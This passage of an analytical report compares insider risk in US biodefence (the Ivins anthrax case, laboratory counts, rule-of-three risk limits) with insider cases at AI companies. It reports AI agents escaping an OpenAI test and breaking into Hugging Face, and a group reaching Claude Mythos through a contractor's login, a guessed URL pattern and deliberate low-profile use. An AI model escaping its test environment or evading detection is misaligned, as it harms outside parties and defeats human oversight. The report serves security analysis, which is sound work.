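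The FBI also suggested that Ivins's motive was to make an anthrax vaccine look more necessary. A private company had lost its approval to make the vaccine, which the Army needed, and Ivins was under pressure to help the company. He thought the vaccine was essential to the institute's anthrax programme. A few days before the letters went out, he emailed a friend a warning about terrorists with anthrax, in language similar to the letters.

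All of this evidence is circumstantial. It is persuasive only when taken together, because many scientists work late and several people may have had access to the flask.

If Ivins was guilty, his employer and the FBI unknowingly let him help investigate his own crime. After the attacks, the FBI brought contaminated evidence to the institute, whose managers assigned Ivins to analyse the spores. He also advised the FBI during the first months of its investigation. In 2003 he and two colleagues received the Defense Department's highest award for civilian employees.

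There were earlier signs of trouble too. Ivins said he had suffered serious mental health problems in the months before the attacks. He told a coworker that he had "incredible paranoid, delusional thoughts at times" and feared he might lose control of his behaviour. In December 2001, when a coworker worried that she had been exposed to spores, he tested the office they shared and decontaminated her desk without recording it or telling his superiors. He took more unauthorised samples the following April. An Army inspection then found that anthrax had escaped from the secure rooms and that safety supervision was lax, but the Army treated this as a safety problem and did not suspect him of the attacks.

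The FBI began to focus on Ivins only in 2007. By then he had passed a lie detector test about the letters and kept his security clearance. In November of that year the institute barred him from its high-containment laboratories. He still held a current certificate under the institute's personnel reliability programme, which was meant to keep unstable or untrustworthy people away from pathogens.

The institute's stock records would not have exposed a theft either. In 1997 the flask held 1,000 millilitres of liquid with 30 billion spores in each millilitre. Ivins recorded what he took out in a notebook, but nobody else was responsible for checking it. Anyone could have hidden an unrecorded removal by topping up the flask with water. That would have diluted the spores, but apparently nobody measured the concentration. Experts told GAO that even a measurement could miss the loss of up to 5% of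 the material, or about 1.5 trillion spores, because of the ordinary error in counting spores.

### What remains disputed

Ivins died of a drug overdose on 29 July 2008, eight days before the FBI publicly called him the "sole culprit", and no court ever tested the evidence against him.

In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published a review of the FBI's science. It concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores in the letters had come from. The genetic similarities were consistent with the spores descending from those in Ivins's flask, but the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising separately in another culture. The committee also found that the spores in the letters had not come straight from the flask, because somebody must have grown a new batch in between.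 It did not judge whether Ivins was guilty or weigh the emails, the late nights or the rest of the detective work.

The attacker would still have been an insider at a defensive laboratory if a colleague of Ivins took the spores from the flask. But if the matching mutations were a coincidence, the attacker may have had nothing to do with the programme, which would remove the best-known example of a biodefence insider. The FBI's account is more likely than either alternative, but any argument that relies on this case alone is at least as uncertain as that account.

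### Money and buildings

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases said that the country had too few secure laboratories to develop drugs and vaccines against a biological attack. Congress and the administration responded with funding, and spending on new biodefense research reached about $1 billion a year. Much of the construction was at universities, where the institute paid for 13 regional laboratories, from Hawaii to Massachusetts. The number of high-security laboratories run by state health departments also rose, from 69 in 2001 to 139 in 2003.

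US guidelines sort laboratories into four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for microbes that can spread through the air and may kill, such as the one that causes tuberculosis. Level 4 is for exotic agents such as the Ebola virus, and staff there work in sealed cabinets or in suits with their own air supply. In its 2007 testimony, GAO counted five level-4 laboratories before the attacks and 15 afterwards. This apparent tripling was partly a forecast, because the 15 included at least one laboratory still being planned. In 2009, GAO found only seven in operation, with the total due to reach 13 once the planned ones opened. In 2024, eight organisations had approval for level-4 work.

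Scientists handle anthrax at level 3 or, for routine diagnosis, at level 2, so level 4 is also the wrong place to look for another Ivins. Growth at level 3 was much larger. Between 2004 and 2008, the number of level-3 laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rose from 415 to 1,362. The number at universities roughly quadrupled, from 120 to 474.

These figures leave out some laboratories because only organisations that hold select agents have to register. Many others built level-3 rooms for future use or for microbes not on the list, and no government agency knew how many there were. Intelligence officials told GAO they would need to know after another attack, because a scientist could take a small sample from a registered laboratory and grow it in an unregistered one.

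### Counting the people

But the growth in laboratories greatly overstates the growth in potential insiders. GAO counted 8,335 people with approved access to select agents at the end of 2004 and 10,365 at the end of 2008, a rise of 24%, while the number of registered level-3 laboratories more than tripled. Part of the difference comes from how laboratories are counted, since an organisation can register either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory.

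At a congressional hearing in November 2017, the subcommittee's vice chairman gave a much lower number, saying the programme oversaw "276 registered laboratories and almost 4,000 individuals" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Concerns Over Federal Select Agent Program Oversight of Dangerous Pathogens*, 2018). If those individuals were the only people with access, the number with access would have fallen by more than half since 2008.

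Both figures seem to be mislabelled. The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC runs jointly with the Department of Agriculture, had 263 registered organisations at the end of 2017, after 15 had left and two had joined that year, so it began the year with 276. Those 276 were organisations, many of them with several laboratories. The programme's 2017 report gives 9,663 people with active approval at the end of 2016. It also records 3,771 approvals granted during 2017, 5% fewer than the year before, so nearly 4,000 were granted in 2016. The vice chairman had apparently quoted one year's approvals as the total. The two are easy to confuse because an approval lasts for several years and only some come up for renewal each year. The programme's own infographic for 2017 gives 3,982 "active" approvals, while its full report gives 9,916.

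The total fell to 8,360 people in 2019 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2020). The program reports 8,902 people at 230 organisations for the end of 2024, down from 291 organisations in 2015.

| End of year | People with approved access |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 8,335 |
| 2005 | 9,603 |
| 2006 | 10,134 |
| 2007 | 10,473 |
| 2008 | 10,365 |
| 2016 | 9,663 |
| 2017 | 9,916 |
| 2019 | 8,360 |
| 2024 | 8,902 |

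The early figures may be too low because they may leave out people approved through the Department of Agriculture, which oversees pathogens of animals and crops. GAO's heading for the figures includes both CDC and the department, but its text lists another 4,149 people approved through the department as of February 2009. If none of them were counted in the 10,365, about 14,500 people had access at that time, and the number has since dropped by 39%. If all of them were, it has dropped by 14%. Either way, fewer people have access now than in 2008, so the workforce stopped expanding long ago.

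Nobody can measure how much the number of people with access to anthrax grew after the 2001 anthrax letters, which is the growth that matters most. The government did not require full registration until November 2003, so there is no count for 2001.

The official count also includes maintenance, security and computer staff, who could do little harm, and misses some people who could do more. In 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after helping with an experiment on a microbe she was not authorised to work with. She was there because she knew how to run the equipment.

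### Nobody added up the risk

GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they were responsible for keeping track of all the level-3 and level-4 laboratories in the country, and all 12 said no. The rules required each registered organisation to assess the risks of its own laboratories, but no agency was responsible for assessing the risks of all the laboratories together, or for working out in advance how much of a threat insiders posed.

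Most of the experts GAO consulted thought that every high-containment laboratory carries some risk and that expansion therefore increases the total, but they could not say by how much. Risk grows in proportion to the number of laboratories if the new ones are as safe as the old, and faster if their staff are less experienced, as GAO feared in 2007. GAO found that no agency was responsible for finding out which was true, and that the government had never worked out how many laboratories it needed. Each agency had paid for laboratories from its own budget, according to its own view of what was required.

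Oversight did not keep up either. In 2004 CDC had 25 inspectors for 415 level-3 laboratories, or about 17 laboratories each. By 2008 it had 28 inspectors for 1,362 laboratories, or about 49 each. Its budget for the work had also fallen, from $14.2 million to $12.1 million. Ghaffarzadegan made a similar assumption in a simulation of guards in which security eventually declined. But GAO found no evaluation of whether inspection quality had suffered, so the resemblance is only a reason for concern.

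Some of the inspectors' effort was also misdirected. At the 2017 hearing, the vice chairman described reviews in which they spent time checking that a "Rob" in one record matched a "Robert" in another. Meanwhile, the programme had not formally assessed which laboratory activities were most dangerous. CDC and the Department of Agriculture also run registered laboratories, so they were partly inspecting their own work.

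### One attack, before the growth

The letters came from the smaller programme that existed before the expansion, which weakens Ebright's argument that a larger field is more dangerous. If the FBI was right, they show that a defensive programme can train, equip and employ an attacker, but not that a programme with twice as many people would produce twice as many attackers.

Comparing the years before and after the letters would not show how growth affects the risk of an attack. The attack caused the expansion, so the earlier period was bound to contain an attack whatever that effect is. A country that had never suffered one might not have expanded its laboratories.

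GAO wrote that if Ivins was guilty, he was one rogue insider in about 60 years, during which several thousand scientists and technicians had the opportunity to do the same. It called the chance of a repeat "historically, very small", but warned that having more scientists with the right expertise might increase the risk from insiders.

These statements are compatible. Even if each person is very unlikely to carry out an attack, adding people raises the expected number of attacks, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Ivins's case suggests that the chance per person is greater than zero. The effect of the workforce's growth depends on the size of that chance, and the years since 2001 provide some evidence about it.

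### What years without an attack can show

The programme states that work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no reported illnesses or deaths among the general public since the programme began in 2003. This implies that there have been no known attacks in which an approved person used material from one of these laboratories to make members of the public ill. The statement is weaker evidence about smaller offences, such as theft. The programme recorded no thefts in 2017 or 2024, but it can record only the thefts that somebody noticed.

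Zero attacks does not mean zero risk, and statisticians have a simple way to work out how much risk remains possible. Count exposure in person-years, where one person-year is one person with access for one year. If p is the yearly chance that one person carries out an attack, the earlier formula gives (1 − p)^n as the chance of no attacks in n person-years. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. The usual limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

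(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The limit is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

With no attacks in 200,000 person-years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/200,000, or 1.5 attacks per 100,000 people a year. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to about that figure.

The real counts lead to similar results. The nine totals in the table above add up to 85,751 person-years, if each year-end figure stands for the whole year. Covering all 21 years from 2004 to 2024 requires estimates for the other 12, which assume that the number of people changed steadily between the known totals. The last row below also adds the 4,149 people approved through the Department of Agriculture to each year from 2004 to 2008, and adjusts the estimates for years up to 2015 to match.

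| Years included | Person-years | Upper limit per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| The nine years with published totals | 85,751 | 3.5 |
| 2004 to 2024, with gaps estimated | About 199,500 | 1.5 |
| The same, with the extra approvals | About 234,800 | 1.3 |

Even the highest of these limits is well below the rate of 1 in 10,000 a year that earlier sections used as an illustration. At that rate, 200,000 person-years would have produced about 20 attacks. Scientists who have passed an FBI records check evidently commit mass murder much less often. But the earlier rate was meant to cover every kind of leak, theft and misuse, and most of those are far more common than an attack.

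The limit is less reassuring when applied to the whole workforce. At 1.5 attacks per 100,000 people a year, the 8,902 people approved in 2024 would carry out about one attack every seven and a half years, and two decades without an attack aren't enough to rule that out. The 2,030 people added between 2004 and 2008 would have added at most one attack every 33 years. That might be acceptable in exchange for better vaccines if the worst case were another five deaths, but not if it were a pandemic.

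The calculation also assumes that every approved person poses the same risk, though they differ greatly. Suppose only one in ten has the skill and access to mount an attack. The clean record then covers only a tenth as many person-years for that group, so the group's limit is ten times as high, at 15 per 100,000. A programme that hired mostly maintenance staff would look steadily safer by this measure, even though their record provides no evidence about its microbiologists.

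The clean record also can't prove that the new rules worked, because one attack is too few to reveal a change in risk in either direction. Suppose that 5,000 people had access for ten years each before the attacks. That would make one attack in 50,000 person-years, or two per 100,000, which is above the limit of 1.5 for the years since. This apparent improvement could be a coincidence. If the danger per person had never changed, the only attack in the combined 250,000 person-years would still have had a one in five chance of falling in the earlier period.

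### Accidents are much more common

Debates about the expansion often mix attacks with accidents, but the evidence for each is quite different. Of the four well-known incidents GAO examined, only Ivins's was deliberate. The others were the infection at Texas A&M, power cuts at CDC's laboratories, and an escape of foot-and-mouth virus from a site at Pirbright in England.

The programme defines a release as a pathogen's escape from the equipment meant to contain it, or an incident that exposes a worker to it. Registered organisations reported 83 releases in 2024, when 8,902 people were approved. That is about 930 releases per 100,000 approved people, more than 600 times the upper limit for attacks. None of the releases made anyone ill. Laboratories have several layers of protection, and a worker who notices an exposure can usually get treatment in time.

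More staff and more laboratories should mean more accidents, all else being equal, but the official figures are a poor test of this. HHS and USDA, the health and agriculture departments, received 83 reports of thefts, losses and releases in almost four years from February 2003, or about 21 a year. The total for 2024 was 282. The number of approved people did not grow thirteenfold in that time, so most of the increase must have another source, such as fuller reporting. Of the 273 releases in 2024, 190 happened at organisations outside the register, such as hospital laboratories that discovered a dangerous microbe in a patient's sample, and shrinking the biodefence programme would not have prevented those.

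Thefts and losses are even harder to interpret, because a thief would want a theft to look like a clerical error. The programme referred all nine losses in 2024 to the FBI. Eight turned out to be record-keeping errors, such as staff using or destroying material without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the organisation found the missing material. The programme also told the FBI about a former employee associated with a loss.

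Some serious mistakes have gone unnoticed for years. Texas A&M did not report the 2006 infection when it should have, and it came to light a year later only because an outside watchdog group was reading the university's documents for another reason. CDC inspectors had visited the campus within two weeks of the accident and seen nothing wrong. Over a decade, an Army laboratory mistakenly shipped live anthrax to almost 200 places around the world because its attempts to kill the bacteria, a step called inactivation, had failed. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many times inactivation had failed between 2003 and 2015.

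These failures make the clean record weaker evidence. An attack that made many people ill would be hard to miss, so there have probably been none. But inspectors overlooked live anthrax being sent by post for ten years, and they could easily have overlooked a scientist taking home one drop. We don't know how many people have stolen something and not yet used it.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

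In both biodefense and AI safety, protective work gives people a good reason to do what an attacker would do. Growing anthrax was Ivins's job, so he did not have to break in or explain why he was doing it. A red-teamer is likewise supposed to ask a model for dangerous things, so a malicious red-teamer's questions would be hard to tell apart from those of colleagues.

AI safety research has also grown in a similar way to biodefense. Many US agencies paid for biodefense laboratories, but no one counted how many there were in total. In AI, each developer, government institute and testing company decides for itself whom to give access, and no one is responsible for the total number of people who have it.

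Pathogens, like computer files, can be copied. Bacteria multiply, so a thief needs only a trace of the original and can leave the rest in place. That is why stock-taking failed at Fort Detrick, and it would fail for model weights too. But a theft of weights may be easier to catch in progress. The weights of a leading model make up a very large file, so a company can limit how fast data leaves its computers and look for unusual transfers, whereas no alarm can detect a drop of liquid in a pocket. A jailbreak is also harder to detect than weights, since it may be short enough to memorise.

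An anthrax attack is also much easier to discover than the theft of a model. Victims fall ill, doctors identify the disease, and the spores are evidence. Even then, the FBI took seven years to name a suspect in the 2001 attacks. Someone who copies a model's weights may harm nobody for months and has good reason to hide the theft. Twenty years without a known theft at an AI company would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than 20 years without a known attack from a biology laboratory.

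The comparison between biodefense staff and AI staff is weakest on skill. Ivins had spent decades working with anthrax, and most of the people on the government's register could not have done what the FBI accused him of. The National Research Council's committee could not say how much time or expertise the powder had required. Someone who steals a model needs only access and the ability to move a file. The thief can then sell it to a buyer who intends harm, and the model may supply some of the expertise the buyer lacks. So a larger share of AI insiders could contribute to a disaster, and they could do it for money, without wanting anyone to die. The limit of 1.5 per 100,000 is for mass attacks by screened biologists, so it shouldn't be applied to thefts by AI staff.

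Growth should be safer in AI than in biology in one way, because AI evaluators can work remotely while the model weights stay where they are. A new biology laboratory needs its own samples, which makes it another place to steal from. Registered organisations received 188 shipments of select agents in 2024. But a single AI developer gave about 50,000 contractors access to models without a biological filter, while the 230 registered biology organisations have an average of only 39 approved people each.

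The US government knew how many people had access to select agents in 2024 and had checked each of them against FBI records. AI has no similar register of people with access to dangerous models, prompts or know-how. Biodefense had none in 2001 either, so the number of people who could have sent the anthrax letters is still unknown. Unless AI developers start keeping comparable counts, nobody will be able to do even this rough calculation for AI.

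## What insider cases at AI companies show

AI companies don't keep a shared record of leaks and thefts either. The evidence is a handful of cases that reached a court, a newspaper or a public file-sharing site. Four facts about each case bear on whether safety research adds to the danger: the person's role, what they accessed, how the case became known, and whether they had that access because of safety work.

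### Weights sent to researchers

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta gave the files only to approved applicants from academia, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. About a week later, somebody posted a link to all four models, a download of roughly 220 gigabytes, on the anonymous message board 4chan. Within another week hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops.

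The source was presumably an approved applicant or someone close to one, but Meta did not publicly name anyone. Meta had granted access through a research programme, partly for safety research, because it wanted outsiders to study bias, toxic answers and false statements in large models. This is the clearest known case of research access leading to a leak. But the recipients held the weights themselves, which an evaluator such as METR does not.

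The leak also did little identifiable harm. LLaMA was not especially dangerous, and in July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download its successor, Llama 2. The leak made a LLaMA model widely available only a few months before Meta chose to do so itself. A leak one week after a model was first offered would matter far more if the model could find security flaws on its own.

### A contractor's login

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the private online forum group that used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation in April 2026 got in with one member's credentials. That member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. David Lindner blamed the unauthorised use on the number of people with access at customer companies, but the reported route did not go through a customer.

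The group still had to find the model, and it worked out the location partly from details exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits and trains people for AI work. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes this step as a guess based on what the breach had revealed about Anthropic's past practices. An executive at a security company told SiliconANGLE that the whole thing had taken only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

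The group used the model regularly for about two weeks before the press found out, and reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that nobody would notice. The case came to light because somebody talked to a journalist. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on documents and on one person, who feared reprisal and asked not to be named. That person supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, so the group probably did have access. The person also said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which is harder to assess.

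Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond that supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems. But it made this statement within a day of the first report, with the inquiry still open, and the group had already gone unnoticed for two weeks.

It is unclear whether safety work created this access. "Evaluates" could mean testing a model for dangerous abilities or choosing the better of two answers, and Anthropic's 50,000 data contractors did both kinds of work. If the forum member was rating answers, the access came from ordinary product development.

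The case also shows that p, the chance that one authorised person fails, can rise without any change in that person. The contractor's login became more useful to outsiders because hackers had broken into a different company. A developer that uses many suppliers may not know when this has happened. Publicity may also raise p. Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck said that Anthropic had in effect challenged people to get in through its marketing. Keeping a model to a small group reduces the number of people who can leak it, but it can also make the secret they hold more tempting.

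### Engineers and trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the only person in these cases who has been convicted of a crime. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The stolen documents contained know-how about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models, but no model weights.

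According to prosecutors, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes application on a company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Ding did this for about a year from May 2022, while also setting up a technology company in China. At one point a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States to hide that Ding was abroad. In December 2023 Google noticed another upload and accepted Ding's assurance that the files were gone. Google learned only after Ding resigned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched its older records and found the earlier uploads, which had been in its logs for up to 19 months.

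xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar accusation in a civil suit. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, alleging that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge issued a temporary order restricting Li's work on generative AI for a competitor. Such an order keeps things as they are while a case proceeds and is not a finding that anybody stole anything. xAI also sued OpenAI, and in February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint, with permission to amend it, because it did not describe wrongdoing by OpenAI itself.

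Both engineers had access through their work building AI systems, so a company with no safety researchers would have been just as exposed.

### A recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October and charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). No court has tried the case, so what follows is the prosecution's version.

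Alfozan was not authorized to use the room, but cameras elsewhere in the office recorded him near it about six times in September. After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and it filmed him going in and checking behind the television. He also left a bag in another room, with his wallet, identification and a second recorder inside. OpenAI said it used its own models to work out what the device was and where it came from. It dismissed Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

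The complaint does not explain what he would have done with the recordings. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November, adds a possible motive. Alfozan was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. A court filing says he had used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives' visits to the country and learn who was likely to meet its ministers. He had also used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars.

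If the charge is true, his access to the building mattered more than his permissions on OpenAI's computers. A recorder picks up what executives say, which may include plans nobody has written down, and limits on copying files would not prevent that. Those limits also would not have flagged his questions about meeting rooms, which any employee might ask. His access to the building did not come from safety work.

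### Who could read the code

Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the recorder did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had complained to senior leaders and the board about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

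The most specific complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

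OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access limits, and that the shared store contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. It has since restricted access to sensitive work, and in August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of the sources. Both accounts can be true, because a thief could learn a lot about how a company builds its models without finding the most closely guarded parts.

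The risk a new safety researcher adds therefore depends on how the company controls access to its other work. If one login opens most of the code, someone hired to study a model's reasoning can also read about unrelated training methods, and adds as much exposure as a new product engineer would. If access is separated by project, the researcher can leak only what the research uses.

### Three dismissed safety researchers

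*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Testing can therefore create risk even when no one is disloyal. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, as well as on the question of whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October.

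OpenAI's account has been consistent but short on detail. It first said that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October it described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it does not dismiss people for that. It also praised the researchers' work and their willingness to challenge ideas.

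OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company did not connect the dismissals with METR or with the Hugging Face investigation.

The researchers gave their side in an open letter on 8 October, addressed to three of the bodies that advise on or oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni each answer a different accusation.

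Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave, orally and never in writing, was that it objected to how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was still writing its policies during the work, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which required talking to outsiders. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

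In Wang's case, an executive had given her access to a mailbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

All three deny being the source of a September article in The Information about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They argue they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempts to get companies to agree on limits. The letter also mentions a rumour that somebody had shared a board-level memo. The three say OpenAI never put that allegation to them.

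Free Press Journal's later report, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, is more specific, saying that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly acted after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging service Signal. The three say that they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. They presumably mean without permission, since METR needed confidential information for its investigation.

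Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Somebody leaking a model design would want to use them, but so would many people who value their privacy. Once the messages are deleted, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can prove what they said.

The two sides agree on more than the public argument suggests. Korbak and Balesni accept that they talked to outsiders about sensitive subjects, and Wang accepts that she opened a message meant for somebody else. The dispute is about whether Korbak, Balesni and Wang stayed within their authority. Although Korbak's job was to talk to METR, a person can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still tell it too much. But a company that was making up its rules during the investigation would have to show which rule he broke and when it had told him about it.

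OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved, who received it or which policies applied. The investigation's findings and the messages it relied on are not public either, so outsiders can't tell whether the case involved a serious leak, a minor breach of procedure or a pretext. Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, put some of these questions to OpenAI on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but that has not been established.

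Their letter also recalled that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If staff become afraid to raise such concerns, or to discuss them with an outside evaluator, the company loses one way of finding faults. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have already made their former coworkers afraid to speak up.

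They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. But on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to place assessors inside the company, and METR appears to be one of them, judging by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Many safety researchers still think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Altman made that promise before the dismissals, so OpenAI may have become more cautious because of them, or it may simply have found the promise too burdensome.

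In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers with links to its safety work, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder reported at the time that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner later said the accusation against him concerned a safety planning document, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He considered this normal practice at OpenAI.

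Safety work led to the access more directly in the 2026 case than in any other, at least for Korbak and Balesni, while Wang got access to the mailbox through recruiting. An engineer who trains models rarely needs to tell outsiders how they work, but an outside investigation can't happen unless somebody inside hands over sensitive information. More outside auditing therefore means more people whose job includes disclosure, and more chances to disagree about what they may disclose. If the three did go too far, the closest description is well-meant disclosure, because OpenAI has spoken of mishandling, not theft or sale.

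### What a handful of cases can show

| Case | Role | What the person reached | How it came to light | Did safety work create the access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Probably an approved outside researcher | Weights | Somebody posted them online | Partly; the programme was for research in general |
| Google, 2022–23 (convicted) | Software engineer | Documents on chips and supercomputers | Google searched its records after learning of his start-up | No |
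| xAI, 2025 (civil suit) | Engineer | Allegedly, files about Grok | xAI investigated after he left | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 (alleged leak) | Two researchers | Unclear | OpenAI dismissed them | Possibly |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Worker at an evaluation contractor | Live access | A source told Bloomberg | Unclear |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 (charged, not tried) | Engineer | Allegedly, conversations in a conference room | OpenAI found the device | No |
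| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 (disputed) | Three safety staff | Disputed | An internal investigation | Yes for two; for the third, the access came from recruiting |

These cases show how material can get out, but they don't show how often insiders fail, because nobody knows how many people had similar access or how many incidents went undiscovered.

The known cases also over-represent people who drew attention to themselves. The LLaMA leaker posted the files in public, a member of the Mythos group or somebody close to it talked to a reporter, and Ding promoted a start-up at a conference. Suppose there had been ten public leaks and ten secret thefts, and that companies or the press had discovered nine of the leaks and one of the thefts. The public record would then show nine leaks and one theft, though the two were equally common. It is therefore only slightly reassuring that the table contains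 no theft of weights for a government.

OpenAI accounts for three of the seven rows. The complaints to Reuters suggest its security was weaker than it should have been, but it is also among the most closely watched companies in the world, and OpenAI itself reported the recorder to the FBI. A company that found a similar device and quietly dismissed the culprit would not appear in the table.

All three people who faced a court were engineers outside safety research, but so are most technical staff, and three cases are far too few to show whether these engineers are more likely to steal than safety researchers. Suppose that safety researchers make up 5% of the people with access and are as likely as anyone else to steal. The chance that none of three cases would involve one is then 0.95³, or 86%. If they were twice as likely as their colleagues to steal, it would still be 74%.

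From these cases, we can guess which incidents a smaller safety field would have prevented. It would not have prevented Ding's thefts or the alleged conduct of Li and Alfozan. Meta could have avoided the LLaMA leak by keeping the weights on its own servers, without turning any researcher away. Whether a smaller field would have prevented the Mythos incident depends on what the contractor was doing. Only the 2026 dismissals clearly arose from safety work, and in that case the outside contacts were part of what allowed METR to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face.

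## Can access limits separate research from risk?

Meta sent LLaMA's weights to outside researchers, and a copy soon reached a public message board. METR tests Claude over a connection to Anthropic's servers, so a dishonest tester could save the model's answers but not the model itself. Because of this difference, some people accept growth in safety research only if tight access rules limit what each researcher can take.

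The expected harm from insiders in a year is roughly the number of people with access (N), times the chance that each one causes a failure (p), times the average harm per failure (H). Ebright would lower N, background checks are meant to lower p, and access limits lower H. If a developer tripled its researchers but a typical failure did a tenth of the damage, the expected harm would fall by 70%. Nobody can measure H, though, and the same access limit may lower it a lot for weights but hardly at all for a jailbreak.

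### Three levels of access for outside testers

The European Union's code of practice calls for AI developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it and time to test it.

At Level 1, testers have black-box access and can also read the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell a model that can't do something from one that is refusing or holding back. They can find obvious dangers but are likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Level 1 keeps the developer's trade secrets fairly safe, but it may endanger the public because testers also get a helpful-only version and can switch off the filters, which is all a malicious tester would need.

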